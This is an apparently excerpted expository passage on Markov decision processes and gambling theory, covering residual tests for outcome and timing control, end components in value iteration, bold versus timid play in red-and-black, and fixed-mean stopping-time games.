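Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a quantity closely related to the residual in their 1965 book on gambling, *How to Gamble If You Must*. *Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill, 1999) summarises their theory, in which a gambler chooses among the gambles available at their current fortune to maximise an expected payoff. The optimal return $V(x)$ is the highest expected payoff the gambler can achieve, or approach arbitrarily closely, from fortune $x$. No gamble available at $x$ can raise the expected value of $V$ above $V(x)$, since $V(x)$ already assumes the best play. A gamble that keeps the expected value equal to $V(x)$ is called conserving, and any other gamble lowers it.

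To apply this to an MDP, let the payoff be 1 for ending in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, so that $V$ is the maximum probability of $j$. When every policy is proper, the outcome condition holds exactly when every action in every state is conserving for every outcome. The residual test checks the same condition without first finding $V$. It uses the outcome probabilities of an arbitrary policy, which equal $V$ if the test succeeds.

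A strategy that uses only conserving gambles can still be suboptimal. Dubins and Sudderth (1977), in *On the Adequacy of Stationary Plans for Gambling Problems*, prove that a stationary strategy is optimal if and only if all its gambles are conserving and, wherever stopping immediately would yield less than $V$, some choice of stopping time brings the expected payoff as close to $V$ as desired. A gambler who always preserves the chance of winning but never stops to collect violates the second condition. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) attributes the two conditions, which it calls "thriftiness" and "equalization", to Dubins and Savage, and notes that every strategy in its own setting meets the second. Every policy also meets the second condition in an MDP where all policies are proper, because the process always reaches an outcome.

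An argument from Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, shows exactly where that assumption matters. Suppose that no action has a positive residual for $j$. Then using any other policy for one step and returning to $\pi$ gives $j$ no more than $h_j$. Repeating the argument gives the same for two steps, and for any number $n$. A policy's probability of reaching $j$ within $n$ steps is therefore at most $h_j$ for every $n$, and so is its probability of ever reaching $j$. Nothing here requires the other policy to end. If all the residuals are zero, no policy of any kind can raise the probability of any outcome. To show that no policy can lower one either, one needs the process to end: the outcome probabilities then sum to 1, so one can fall only if another rises. (At fair odds, Ross remarks, any betting strategy that never aims past the target is optimal.)

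### When the process can go on forever

The simplest model with an improper policy has one transient state $s$ and two actions. "Go" leads to $A$ or $B$ with probability 0.5 each, and "wait" stays in $s$. Waiting $k$ times and then going takes $k+1$ steps and leaves the outcome at 50/50 for any finite $k$, but waiting forever leads to neither outcome.

"Wait" has a residual of $h_A(s)-h_A(s)=0$ for any $h_A(s)$, so checking the residual alone cannot detect the problem. Ross gives a counterexample of the same form for minimising costs. In one state, a decision-maker can stay at no cost or leave, at a cost of 1, for a state with no costs. The policy of leaving satisfies the usual equation for an optimal policy, because staying once and then leaving also costs 1, but it is not optimal because staying forever costs nothing.

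The process can linger in an end component, which is a nonempty set of states together with some of the actions available in them. These actions never lead out of the set, and they can move the process from any state in the set to any other with positive probability. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) cites Luca de Alfaro's 1999 theorem that, under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An absorbing state is an end component by itself, so a run that never ends must eventually settle in an end component made of transient states. A finite model therefore has an improper policy exactly when it has an end component of this kind.

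The residual test still works if we compare only proper policies. Suppose that at least one stationary policy $\pi$ is proper, and take $h_j$ from it. Then all proper policies give the same outcome probabilities from every state if and only if all the residuals are zero. The earlier proof needs almost no change. Its first half requires the process to be certain to end under the policy being compared with $\pi$, which is now part of the hypothesis. Its second half compares $\pi$ with a policy that deviates for one step, which is also proper because it follows $\pi$ from then on.

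The reference policy must be proper as well, since $I-Q$ has no inverse for an improper one.

If all residuals are zero, $h_j$ must have the same value throughout an end component of transient states. From a state in the component where $h_j$ is largest, a component action leads to states whose average $h_j$ equals this maximum, so all of them must have it too. Repeating the argument covers the whole component. Intuitively, a decision-maker can move around inside the component until the process reaches the state with the preferred exit, and these moves only take time. If one exit led to $A$ with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6, choosing between them would change the probability of $A$.

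With such a component, a proper policy can postpone the ending for as long as the decision-maker likes. The policy "go with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step" takes $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, which has no upper limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A proper policy can even have an infinite mean. Suppose the decision-maker goes with probability $\tfrac12$ at the first step, $\tfrac13$ at the second, $\tfrac14$ at the third and so on. The probability of still being in $s$ after $n$ steps is

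$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\cdots\times\tfrac{n}{n+1}=\frac1{n+1}.$$

The probability that the process is still running after $n$ steps tends to zero, so the process is certain to end and the outcome is still exactly 50/50. The mean time is the sum of these probabilities from $n=0$, $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$, which is infinite. The process can be certain to end and still have an infinite mean time only because the policy is not stationary.

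### Counting "never" as an outcome

If policies may wait forever and "never" counts as an outcome, then a policy can change the outcome probabilities in the example. The decision-maker can give $A$ any probability from 0 to 0.5 by deciding at random, before the first step, whether to go or to wait forever.

The residual test gives the same result if the model is changed first. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* describes a "collapsed" model that replaces each largest possible end component with a single state and adds an action called STAY for remaining there forever. In the example, the collapsed state has the actions "go" and STAY, and STAY leads to a new absorbing state "never". Every policy in this model is certain to end in $A$, $B$ or "never", so the ordinary test applies. Under "go", the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The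 residuals of STAY are therefore $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and $+1$, so the outcome condition fails.

The same happens in every model that has a proper policy and a reachable end component of transient states. The proper policy gives "never" probability 0 and STAY gives it probability 1, so the residual is always 1. If "never" counts as an outcome, an analyst who finds such a component can report, without computing any $h_j$, that the outcome condition fails.

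If the residuals are zero, Ross's argument shows that no policy, even one that waits forever, can raise the probability of an outcome above $h_j$. Waiting forever can therefore only lower the probabilities of the ordinary outcomes, though not necessarily evenly. Suppose the process moves from its start to $p$ or $q$ with probability 0.5 each. "Go" leads to $A$ with probability 0.9 from $p$ and 0.1 from $q$, and otherwise to $B$. Both states also allow waiting. Every proper policy gives $A$ probability 0.5. A decision-maker who goes from $p$ and waits forever in $q$ lowers this to 0.45, but the process then ends only half the time, and 90% of the runs that end reach $A$. Restricting a claim to policies that are sure to end the process is therefore different from allowing every policy and looking only at the runs that ended.

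### Solvers and end components

Many model checkers find minimum and maximum probabilities by value iteration. The solver starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the best expected next value among the available actions. If the initial guess is 0 at every transient state, the values rise towards the maximum. But *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) warns that one can't tell from these values how far they are from the maximum.

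A solver that stops when its values change by less than a fixed threshold can report a badly wrong probability if the process is slow. Suppose the only action in $s$ stays there with probability 0.999999 and leads to $A$ or $B$ with probability 0.0000005 each. The probability of eventually reaching $A$ is 0.5. The first update changes the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005, so a solver with a threshold of 0.000001 would stop there and report a probability near zero.

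Interval iteration deals with this by running a second sequence down from 1 and stopping when the two sequences are close. This works when there are no end components of transient states. In the example with "wait", the upper sequence for the maximum probability of $A$ starts at 1, and each update takes the larger of 1 (from waiting) and 0.5 (from going), so the sequence stays at 1 although the true maximum is 0.5. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) calls such a value a "spurious fixpoint". According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024), the limit from above can differ from the true value only if end components are present.

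The minimum has the opposite difficulty. Starting from 0, each update takes the smaller of 0 and 0.5, so the value stays at 0. Starting from 1, the value falls to 0.5 and stays there. The first limit is the minimum over all policies, and the second is the minimum over proper ones. The equation $x=\min(x,0.5)$ holds for every number from 0 to 0.5, so it does not determine either minimum. Li and colleagues find the same ambiguity in an example where a policy can, in every state, either stay put or move to the failure state. They remove it by first finding all the states from which a policy can avoid failure with certainty and setting their values to 0. The equation for the remaining states then has a single solution.

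An analyst who takes such a solver's lower bound on the minimum probability of $A$ and its upper bound on the maximum would conclude that the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The true range is 0 to 0.5 if a policy can wait forever, and the probability is exactly 0.5 otherwise.

A faster method called sound value iteration also requires the process to have some chance of leaving. It tracks the probability $r$ of having reached the target within $k$ steps and the probability $c$ of still running. If the process is back in the same state after those steps, the value $x$ satisfies $x=r+cx$, so $x=r/(1-c)$. For the action "slow" in the two-speed example, one step gives $r=0.05$ and $c=0.9$, so $x=0.5$. For "wait", $r=0$ and $c=1$, and the equation becomes $x=x$, which doesn't determine $x$. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) reports this failure in a one-state end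 component, where the upper bound remains at 1 while the true value is ½.

Collapsing end components repairs these methods. *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (2019) describes the construction, which merges the states of each largest possible end component into one state and keeps only the actions that do not belong to the component. *Sound Value Iteration* notes that the merged model has the same maximum reachability probability as the original, and that the iteration then converges from above as well as from below. The maximum is unchanged because a decision-maker in any state of a component can move to the best exit, so all its states have the same maximum probability of reaching a target outside it. In the example, collapsing removes "wait" and leaves only "go", so the minimum and maximum are both 0.5.

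That minimum applies to proper policies, under which the process is sure to end. Collapsing removes the option of staying forever, so if the claim allows that option, the analyst has to restore it as a STAY action before computing a minimum. The residual test needs no iteration if the analyst solves the linear system directly for a proper reference policy. The analyst still has to decide whether the claim allows waiting forever, because zero residuals establish the outcome condition only for proper policies.

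## Betting at fair and unfair odds: the check worked through

Red-and-black is a gambling game named after the colour bets in roulette. A player with $x$ units of money bets repeatedly at even money until they have either nothing or a target of $a$ units. Each bet wins with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the player chooses only how much to stake. Here the stake $y$ is a whole number from 1 to $\min(x,a-x)$, so the player never bets more than they have or need to reach the target. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, use the same rules.

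As an MDP, the game has the fortunes $0,1,\dots,a$ as states, the stakes as actions, and two outcomes, ruin at 0 and success at $a$. Every policy is proper, because $a-1$ losses in a row ruin any player who has not already finished. This requires the minimum stake of 1, since a stake of 0 would be the action "wait" from the previous section. With a target of 3, the only possible stake is 1, so the player has no choice. The smallest target that allows a choice is 4, where a player with 2 units can stake 1 or 2.

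### The residuals at fair odds

Take "timid play", which always stakes 1, as the reference policy. At $p=\tfrac12$ its probability of success from $x$ is $h(x)=x/a$, because this function is 0 at ruin, 1 at the target, and equal to the average of its two neighbouring values everywhere in between. The residual of any stake $y$ is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{x+y}{a}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{x-y}{a}-\frac{x}{a}=0.$$

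All the residuals are zero, so no betting scheme changes the chance of success. This includes schemes that depend on past results, such as doubling the stake after every loss.

The timing, however, does depend on the policy. Under timid play, the mean number of games is $x(a-x)$. This satisfies the equation for mean absorption time, because the average of $(x-1)(a-x+1)$ and $(x+1)(a-x-1)$ is $x(a-x)-1$, and the game just played adds 1.

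"Bold play" stakes $\min(x,a-x)$, the smaller of what the player has and what they still need. Below half the target, a loss ends the game and a win doubles the fortune. Above half, a win ends the game and a loss leaves $2x-a$. In both cases, if the game continues, the new value of $x/a$ is the old one with the first digit after the binary point removed. For example, $\tfrac38$ is 0.011 in binary, and a player who starts with 3 units out of 8 goes to $\tfrac68$ (0.11) if the game continues, and then to $\tfrac48$ (0.1) if it continues again, where the next bet always ends the game.

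If $x/a$ has $r$ binary digits, bold play therefore takes at most $r$ games. Each game before the $r$th ends play with probability $\tfrac12$, so the mean is

$$1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\frac1{2^{r-1}}=2-\frac1{2^{r-1}}.$$

Siegrist gives the same formula in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after Dubins and Savage's book, and adds that the mean is exactly 2 if the binary expansion never ends, as with 3 units out of 10.

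For a target of 8 at fair odds, the two policies compare as follows.

| Starting fortune | Chance of success, any policy | Binary digits of $x/8$ | Mean games, timid | Mean games, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3 | 15 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 3 | 15 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 3/4 | 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 3 | 7 | 1.75 |

The gap in playing time widens with the target. A player who starts with 50 units and wants 100 has an even chance of success under any policy, but bold play takes one game and timid play takes 2,500 on average.

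### Why timid play lasts longest

At fair odds, the expected sum of the squared stakes is the same under every policy. Let $X_n$ be the fortune after $n$ games and $Y$ the next stake. The next fortune is $X_n+Y$ or $X_n-Y$ with equal probability, so its expected square is

$$\tfrac12(X_n+Y)^2+\tfrac12(X_n-Y)^2=X_n^2+Y^2.$$

Each game thus raises the expected squared fortune by the square of its stake, however the player chose that stake. Adding this up over the first $n$ games gives the expected squared fortune at that point minus $x^2$. As $n$ grows, the squared fortune, which never exceeds $a^2$, settles at $a^2$ with probability $x/a$ and at 0 otherwise. Hence

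$$E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}Y_k^2\Big]=a^2\cdot\frac{x}{a}-x^2=x(a-x),$$

where $Y_k$ is the stake in game $k$ and $T$ is the number of games.

Every stake is at least 1, so the number of games is at most the sum of the squared stakes, and its mean is at most $x(a-x)$. Timid play attains this maximum, and any policy with a positive probability of staking more than 1 gives a lower mean. From 3 units out of 8, bold play stakes 3, then 2 with probability $\tfrac12$, then 4 with probability $\tfrac14$. The expected sum of squares is $9+2+4=15$, which equals $x(a-x)$, but play lasts only 1.75 games on average.

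Timid play also gives the largest probability of still playing after any given number of games. Ross proves this for a player at fair or favourable odds who has no target and plays until broke. His argument also works with a target if the odds are fair. Suppose one player with fortune $x$ stakes $y$ once and then plays timidly, while another with the same fortune plays timidly from the start. Each is equally likely to reach $x+y$ or $x-y$ first. The first player gets there in one game and the second takes at least one, so the second is at least as likely to still be playing after any given number of games.

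### Why bold play is shortest

For a target of 8, dynamic programming finds the fastest policy by comparing the actions available in each state using the values of the states they lead to. The squared-stakes identity does not show which policy is fastest, because the largest possible stake depends on the player's fortune. The table gives the mean number of games for a player who makes the stated stake once and then plays boldly. For example, a player with 3 units who stakes 1 moves to 4 or 2, so the mean number of games is $1+\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times1.5=2.25$.

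| Fortune | Stake 1 | Stake 2 | Stake 3 | Stake 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.75 | – |
| 4 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1 |

Fortunes 5, 6 and 7 mirror 3, 2 and 1. The last entry in each row is for the bold stake and is always the smallest, so deviating once from bold play never shortens the game on average. Since every policy is proper, the step-by-step argument from the previous section extends this to any number of deviations, so bold play has the smallest mean duration of all policies. Ross proves this for every target and every $p$.

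### A small house edge

Now let $p=0.45$, with 4 units and a target of 8. Bold play succeeds with probability 0.45 after one game. For timid play, the formulas in Random's *Timid Play*, part of an online probability textbook, use the ratio $r=(1-p)/p$. (This $r$ has nothing to do with binary digits.) The probability of success and the mean number of games are

$$f(x)=\frac{r^x-1}{r^a-1},\qquad g(x)=\frac{x-a\,f(x)}{1-2p}.$$

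Here $r=\tfrac{11}{9}$, so timid play succeeds with probability 0.309 and takes 15.2 games on average.

| Stake, starting from 4 | Chance of success | Mean games | Mean total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.309 | 15.24 | 15.24 |
| Always 2 | 0.401 | 3.96 | 7.92 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1 | 4 |

The last column explains the second. The player loses an average of $1-2p=0.1$ units for each unit staked, and their mean final fortune is $a$ times the probability of success. If $S$ is the total amount staked over the whole game, then

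$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{x-(1-2p)\,E[S]}{a}.$$

Timid play stakes 15.24 units on average, which costs 1.524 units and leaves a mean final fortune of 2.476, or 0.309 of the target. At $p=\tfrac12$ the coefficient of $E[S]$ is zero, so the amount staked doesn't affect the chance of success. At any other odds, two policies give the same chance of success only if they stake the same total on average.

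The mean playing time of 15.2 games is below the 16 games at fair odds. Evans, Peköz and Righter (2023), in *Increasing Gambler's Ruin Duration and Brownian Motion Exit Times*, prove that when two players start with equal amounts and bet one unit at a time, fairer games make longer playing times more likely. The result can fail when the starting amounts are unequal. From 5 units out of 8, timid play takes about 15.3 games on average at $p=0.45$ but only 15 at fair odds, because the house edge tends to move the player's holdings back towards the middle.

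### The residuals at other odds

With timid play as the reference policy, the residual of staking all 4 units is $0.45-0.309=0.141$. Staking 2 or 3 once and then returning to timid play also helps, with residuals of 0.023 and 0.069. For any odds other than fair, substituting $f$ into the residual and factorising gives

$$\delta(x,y)=\frac{r^x\,(r^y-1)(1-r^{1-y})}{(1+r)(r^a-1)}.$$

For $y=1$ the second bracket is zero, as it should be for the reference policy's own action. For $y\ge2$ the two brackets have the same sign, so their product is positive and the residual has the sign of $r^a-1$. The residual is therefore nonzero, positive if $p<\tfrac12$ and negative if $p>\tfrac12$.

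If the target is at least 4, a player who has not finished can always reach a fortune that allows a stake of 2. The residual test therefore shows that, from every starting fortune strictly between 0 and $a$, the player has delay-only control at $p=\tfrac12$ and outcome control at every other $p$ between 0 and 1. Even an edge of one in a million breaks the outcome condition, though its effect on the outcome may be tiny if the target is small.

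### The best and worst policies

The signs of the residuals also show that timid play is the worst policy at unfair odds and the best at favourable ones. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is the best policy at unfair odds. This is much harder to prove because the success probability under bold play has no simple formula. As a function of $x/a$, it is continuous and strictly increasing, but Random notes that its slope is zero at almost every point unless the odds are fair. The proof works through fractions with more and more binary digits.

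Ekhad and Zeilberger credit Dubins and Savage with both optimality results, but Ross credits Dubins and Savage only with the one for bold play. He wrote in 1972 that the result for timid play seemed to be well known but never specifically proved in print, and he proved it. He also points out that one player's losses are the other's winnings, so bold play must be the worst policy at favourable odds. A player who starts with 4 units and aims for 8 at $p=0.45$ therefore has a success probability between 0.309 and 0.45, depending on the policy.

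A question in Random's *Red and Black* is whether a player can maximise both the chance of success and the mean playing time. Timid play has the lowest chance of success at unfair odds and the highest at favourable odds, so by the total-stake formula it has the largest mean total stake in both cases. It also spreads that total over the most games, because no stake can be below 1. Timid play therefore has the longest mean playing time at any odds. The player can maximise both quantities at favourable odds, but must choose between them at unfair odds. At fair odds, the choice of strategy affects only the playing time.

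Even when timid play gives the longest mean playing time, another policy can give a better chance of lasting a given number of games. In an example from Ross, a player with 2 units wins each game with probability 0.1. Timid play gives them a 4.4% chance of playing at least five games. If they first stake both units and then play timidly, the chance is 10%, because winning the first game leaves them with 4 units, enough for four more games. Ross's player has no target, but a target of 8 would give the same figures, since neither policy can reach it in four games.

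At favourable odds, some policies differ greatly in timing but very little in outcome. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a player with 100 units, a target of 200 and $p=0.6$. Bold play succeeds with probability 0.6 in one game. Timid play is almost certain to succeed but takes 500 games on average. Staking about a tenth of the current fortune succeeds with probability 0.99988 in about 45 games. By the total-stake formula, a player using this last policy stakes 499.9 units in total on average, almost the same as in timid play, but stakes about eleven units per game. Because the last two policies have slightly different probabilities of success, a player who can choose only between them still has outcome control in the strict sense.

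The favourable case also depends on the minimum stake. Without one, a player can bring the chance of success as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough fixed stake, and Random's *Optimal Strategies* concludes that no optimal strategy exists. But a player can succeed with probability 1 by staking a small enough fixed fraction of their current fortune, or the amount they still need if that is less. A loss then never takes the whole fortune, and because the logarithm of the fortune rises on average, the player eventually reaches the target.

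House rules can change which policy is best at unfair odds. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, consider a cap on stakes. Staking as boldly as the cap allows is still optimal if the cap is the target divided by a whole number, but not necessarily otherwise. According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Dubins showed that bold play need not be optimal if the chance of winning varies with the player's fortune, even if that chance is always below one half. At fair odds a cap on stakes cannot affect the chance of success, because it only removes actions whose residuals are zero.

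### Delay-only control among the best policies

When all policies are allowed, only fair odds give delay-only control. A smaller class of policies can have the property at unfair odds too, because bold play is not the only optimal policy. Siegrist describes a "second order" version in which a player below half the target first plays boldly for the halfway point. A player at exactly half stakes everything, and a player above half plays boldly for the target without letting their fortune fall below halfway.

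When the gambler has 3 units and a target of 8, ordinary bold play stakes 3 and the second-order version stakes 1. At $p=0.45$ the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy from 3 units | Chance of success | Mean total staked | Mean games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 0.314 | 4.89 | 1.70 |
| Second-order bold play | 0.314 | 4.89 | 2.25 |

A player who insists on the best possible chance of success can therefore choose between a shorter and a longer game from 3 units, but not from 4, where staking all 4 is the only conserving action. If the casino accepts fractional stakes, the same construction gives infinitely many optimal policies, and Siegrist notes that some of them can take a large number of games on average.

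## Checking what policies can do to the timing

The decision-maker controls the timing if two policies have different mean absorption times. Standard algorithms can find the shortest and longest possible means. If these are equal, the decision-maker may still control the timing, because policies with the same mean can have different distributions of $T$.

### The shortest and longest mean times

Suppose that each step costs one unit and that all the absorbing states are merged into one destination. The total cost of a run is then $T$, and minimising its mean is a stochastic shortest path problem. The shortest and longest mean times satisfy

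$$t_{\min}(s)=1+\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,t_{\min}(s'),\qquad t_{\max}(s)=1+\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,t_{\max}(s'),$$

and both are zero at the destination.

*Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) recalls the standard theorem for the minimum. If at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from some state, then the equation has a unique solution, and choosing a minimising action in every state gives an optimal policy. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) points out that the second condition holds automatically when every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. The theorem therefore applies to $t_{\min}$ whenever a proper policy exists.

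One can find the maximum mean time by assigning $-1$ to each step and minimising the total, but a run that never ends then has a total of minus infinity. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, notes that the longest mean times are finite if and only if every policy is proper. Otherwise the decision-maker can postpone the ending without limit, for example by repeatedly choosing the action "wait".

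Policy iteration can find the minimum mean time. It starts with a proper policy, computes the mean times $t$ under it, switches each state to the action with the smallest $1+\sum P(s'|s,a)\,t(s')$, and repeats until nothing changes. In the earlier model with states $u$ and $v$, taking action 1 everywhere gives means of 1.4 steps from $u$ and 1 from $v$. Taking action 2 once and then returning to action 1 would give 1.67 and 1.7, so action 1 is the fastest choice in both states. Taking action 2 everywhere gives 2.5 and 2.25, and taking action 1 once would lower these to 1.9 and 1, so action 2 is the slowest choice in both. The decision-maker can pick one of these two policies at random before starting, so the mean time from $u$ can be anything from 1.4 to 2.5 steps.

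### When no policy changes the mean

To learn only whether the mean can change at all, one can skip the optimisation and use a test like the one for outcomes. Let $t$ be the mean times under one proper stationary policy $\pi$, and define the timing residual

$$\rho(s,a)=1+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,t(s')-t(s).$$

This is the change in the mean time when the decision-maker takes $a$ once and then follows $\pi$. The timing residuals are all zero if and only if no policy changes the mean time from any state.

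If one of them is not zero, the policy that deviates once has a different mean. If they are all zero, each step lowers the expected value of $t$ by exactly 1, whatever the decision-maker does. After $n$ steps,

$$t(s)=E[\min(T,n)]+E\big[t(X_n)\,\mathbf 1_{\{T>n\}}\big].$$

The last term is nonnegative, so $E[\min(T,n)]\le t(s)$ for every $n$, and $E[T]$ is therefore finite. This means the process ends with probability 1, so the last term tends to zero as $n$ grows, and $E[T]=t(s)$.

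This proof shows that other policies are proper rather than assuming it, so the analyst does not have to search for end components first. "Wait" had a residual of zero in the outcome test, but its timing residual is $1+t(s)-t(s)=1$.

Small timing residuals also limit the range of means. Hansen describes a general bound that multiplies the largest residual by the expected number of steps, which is often hard to bound. Here the expected number of steps is the very quantity of interest. If no residual exceeds $\varepsilon<1$ in size, then $E[T]\le t(s)+\varepsilon E[T]$, and the same reasoning gives a lower bound:

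$$\frac{t(s)}{1+\varepsilon}\le E[T]\le\frac{t(s)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With a reference mean of 100 steps and residuals of at most 0.01, every policy's mean lies between about 99 and 101 steps.

### A game with a fixed mean and a variable spread

Grigorescu and Yao (2016), in *Maximizing the Variance of the Time to Ruin in a Multiplayer Game*, study games that, like the ring of tokens, have a duration with a fixed mean but a variable distribution. Several players each start with a whole number of units. In each round, a controller picks two players who still have units, and they flip a fair coin for one unit. A player with none is out, and the game ends when one player has them all. The outcome is which player wins.

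The controller cannot change any player's probability of winning. In each round a player either sits out or makes a fair bet, so their fortune is a martingale. The fortune ends at either zero or $N$, the total number of units, so a player who starts with $x_i$ units wins with probability $x_i/N$.

The mean duration is the sum of the products of the players' fortunes, taken over all pairs:

$$t(x)=\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j.$$

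To check this, suppose that $i$ and $j$ play. Their product becomes $(x_i+1)(x_j-1)$ or $(x_i-1)(x_j+1)$, whose average is $x_ix_j-1$. Their products with any third player $k$ still add up to $(x_i+x_j)x_k$. Every pick therefore lowers the expected value of $t$ by 1, so all the timing residuals are zero. Grigorescu and Yao credit the result to a 2009 paper by Ross and give their own short proof, which uses the fact that the sum of the squared fortunes rises by 2 per round on average.

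The variance does depend on the picks. When $i$ and $j$ play, the expected remaining time moves up or down by $x_i-x_j$ relative to its average, depending on who wins. This contributes $(x_i-x_j)^2$ to the variance, so

$$V(x)=\tfrac12V(\text{after } i \text{ wins})+\tfrac12V(\text{after } j \text{ wins})+(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

When only two players are left, no choices remain, and Grigorescu and Yao give the variance of the remaining time as $\tfrac13x_1x_2(x_1^2+x_2^2-2)$. This equals 8 for both fortunes (3, 1) and (2, 2).

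With three players holding fortunes (2, 1, 1), the game lasts $2+2+1=5$ rounds on average. If the two poorer players meet first, one goes out and the other has 2 units. That round always leads to (2, 2), so it adds nothing to the variance of the game's length, which is 8.

If instead the richest player always plays while three remain, the first round leads to (3, 1) half the time and otherwise back to fortunes of 2, 1 and 1 in a different order. The variance therefore satisfies $V=\tfrac12\times8+\tfrac12V+1$, so $V=10$.

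| Picks from (2, 1, 1) | Mean | Variance | $T\le2$ | $T\le3$ | $T\le4$ | $T\le5$ | $T\le6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poorer players first | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Richest always plays while three remain | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.656 | 0.766 |

Keeping the richest player in makes the game more likely to end within two rounds but less likely to end within three, so neither policy is faster in every respect. This is delay-only control even though the mean number of rounds never changes.

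Grigorescu and Yao prove that always picking the two richest players is the only strategy that gives the largest variance. They leave finding the smallest variance as an open problem. The natural candidate, always picking the two poorest players, does not always achieve it. For fortunes (1, 2, 2), that strategy gives a variance of 24, but letting the two players with 2 units play once and then matching the loser against the player with 1 unit gives 22.

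A fixed mean makes such problems easier. Maximising the variance is then the same as maximising the mean of $T^2$, which the controller can do by working backwards through the states with the recursion above. In general, the variance also depends on the square of a mean that the policy can change. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (Piribauer, 2024) gives an exponential-time algorithm for the maximum variance of accumulated rewards, which include the absorption time (a reward of 1 per step). A policy that achieves this maximum may need both memory and randomisation.

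Piribauer also proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how much choices, rather than chance, contribute to the differences between runs. Imagine two independent runs under two policies, chosen to make the expected squared difference between their results as large as possible. Half of that difference is

$$\tfrac12\big(V_1+V_2+(E_1-E_2)^2\big),$$

where $E_1,E_2$ and $V_1,V_2$ are the two policies' means and variances. The score is the proportion by which this exceeds the largest variance under a single policy. If all policies have the same mean, the last term vanishes and the score is 0. The score for the duration of the (2, 1, 1) game is therefore 0, although the controller can change the chance of finishing within two rounds from 0 to 25%.

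Policies can change the distribution of the ending time without changing its mean or variance, so checking only those two can miss an effect on timing. Suppose one action makes the process end after 1 step with probability $\tfrac14$ and after 3 steps otherwise, while another makes it end after 2 steps with probability $\tfrac34$ and after 4 steps otherwise. Both give a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.75, but they have no possible ending time in common.

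### Gathering evidence at a limited rate

A model from economics has a fixed mean stopping time under narrower conditions. *Information Acquisition and Time-Risk Preference* (Chen and Zhong, 2024) models an agent who wants to know whether a statement is true and stops when the probability they assign to it reaches an upper or lower threshold. The agent can learn in almost any way, including waiting for rare decisive evidence or collecting weak evidence continuously. The only limit is on how fast their uncertainty can fall on average.

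A rational agent's expected future belief equals its present belief, so the belief is a martingale. If the belief starts at $b$ and stops exactly at the lower threshold $\ell$ or the upper threshold $r$, it stops at $r$ with probability $(b-\ell)/(r-\ell)$, no matter how the agent learns.

Chen and Zhong measure uncertainty by a concave function $U$ of the belief, scaled to be zero at both thresholds, and allow its expected value to fall by at most one unit per unit of time. If the agent always learns at the full rate, then

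$$E[T]=U(b)-E[U(\text{final belief})].$$

The mean time to stop is $U(b)$ if the belief stops exactly at a threshold. The 2024 draft says that every strategy that always uses the full rate has this mean, but its definition of a strategy also allows the belief to jump past a threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, the belief starts at 0.5, and $U(b)=4b(1-b)-0.36$. An agent who stops exactly at the thresholds needs 0.64 units of time on average. An agent who learns only from conclusive proof ends with a belief of 0 or 1, where $U=-0.36$, and needs 1 unit on average.

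Jumping past a threshold can also change the probability of reaching each one. The belief's mean must remain 0.5, so if the belief can end only at 0.1 or 1, it must end at 1 with probability $0.4/0.9\approx0.444$. Without the jump, the probability of ending on the upper side would be 0.5. The model has delay-only control with a fixed mean time only if the agent always learns at the full rate and stops exactly at the thresholds. Learning more slowly preserves the outcome probabilities but raises the mean time.

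An earlier version of the idea avoids the problem by fixing the distribution of final beliefs from the start. Zhong (2018), in *Time preference and information acquisition*, shows that the mean then exceeds its minimum only if the agent leaves learning capacity unused or learns more than the decision requires. His example starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1, with $U(b)=4b(1-b)$, so the mean is 1 for all three of these strategies:

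- Under "pure accumulation", the belief moves steadily away from 0.5, with occasional jumps to the mirror-image belief on the other side. The jumps do not change the uncertainty, which falls at a constant rate, so the agent finishes at exactly time 1.
- Under "Gaussian learning", the belief moves continuously and at random, like a particle in Brownian motion, until it reaches 0 or 1.
- Under "Poisson learning", the belief stays at 0.5 until conclusive proof arrives, which happens at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time. The finishing time has an exponential distribution.

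The figures below follow from the three distributions.

| Strategy | Mean time | Variance | Finished by time 0.5 | Still learning at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure accumulation | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian learning | 1 | 0.67 | 31% | 11% |
| Poisson learning | 1 | 1 | 39% | 14% |

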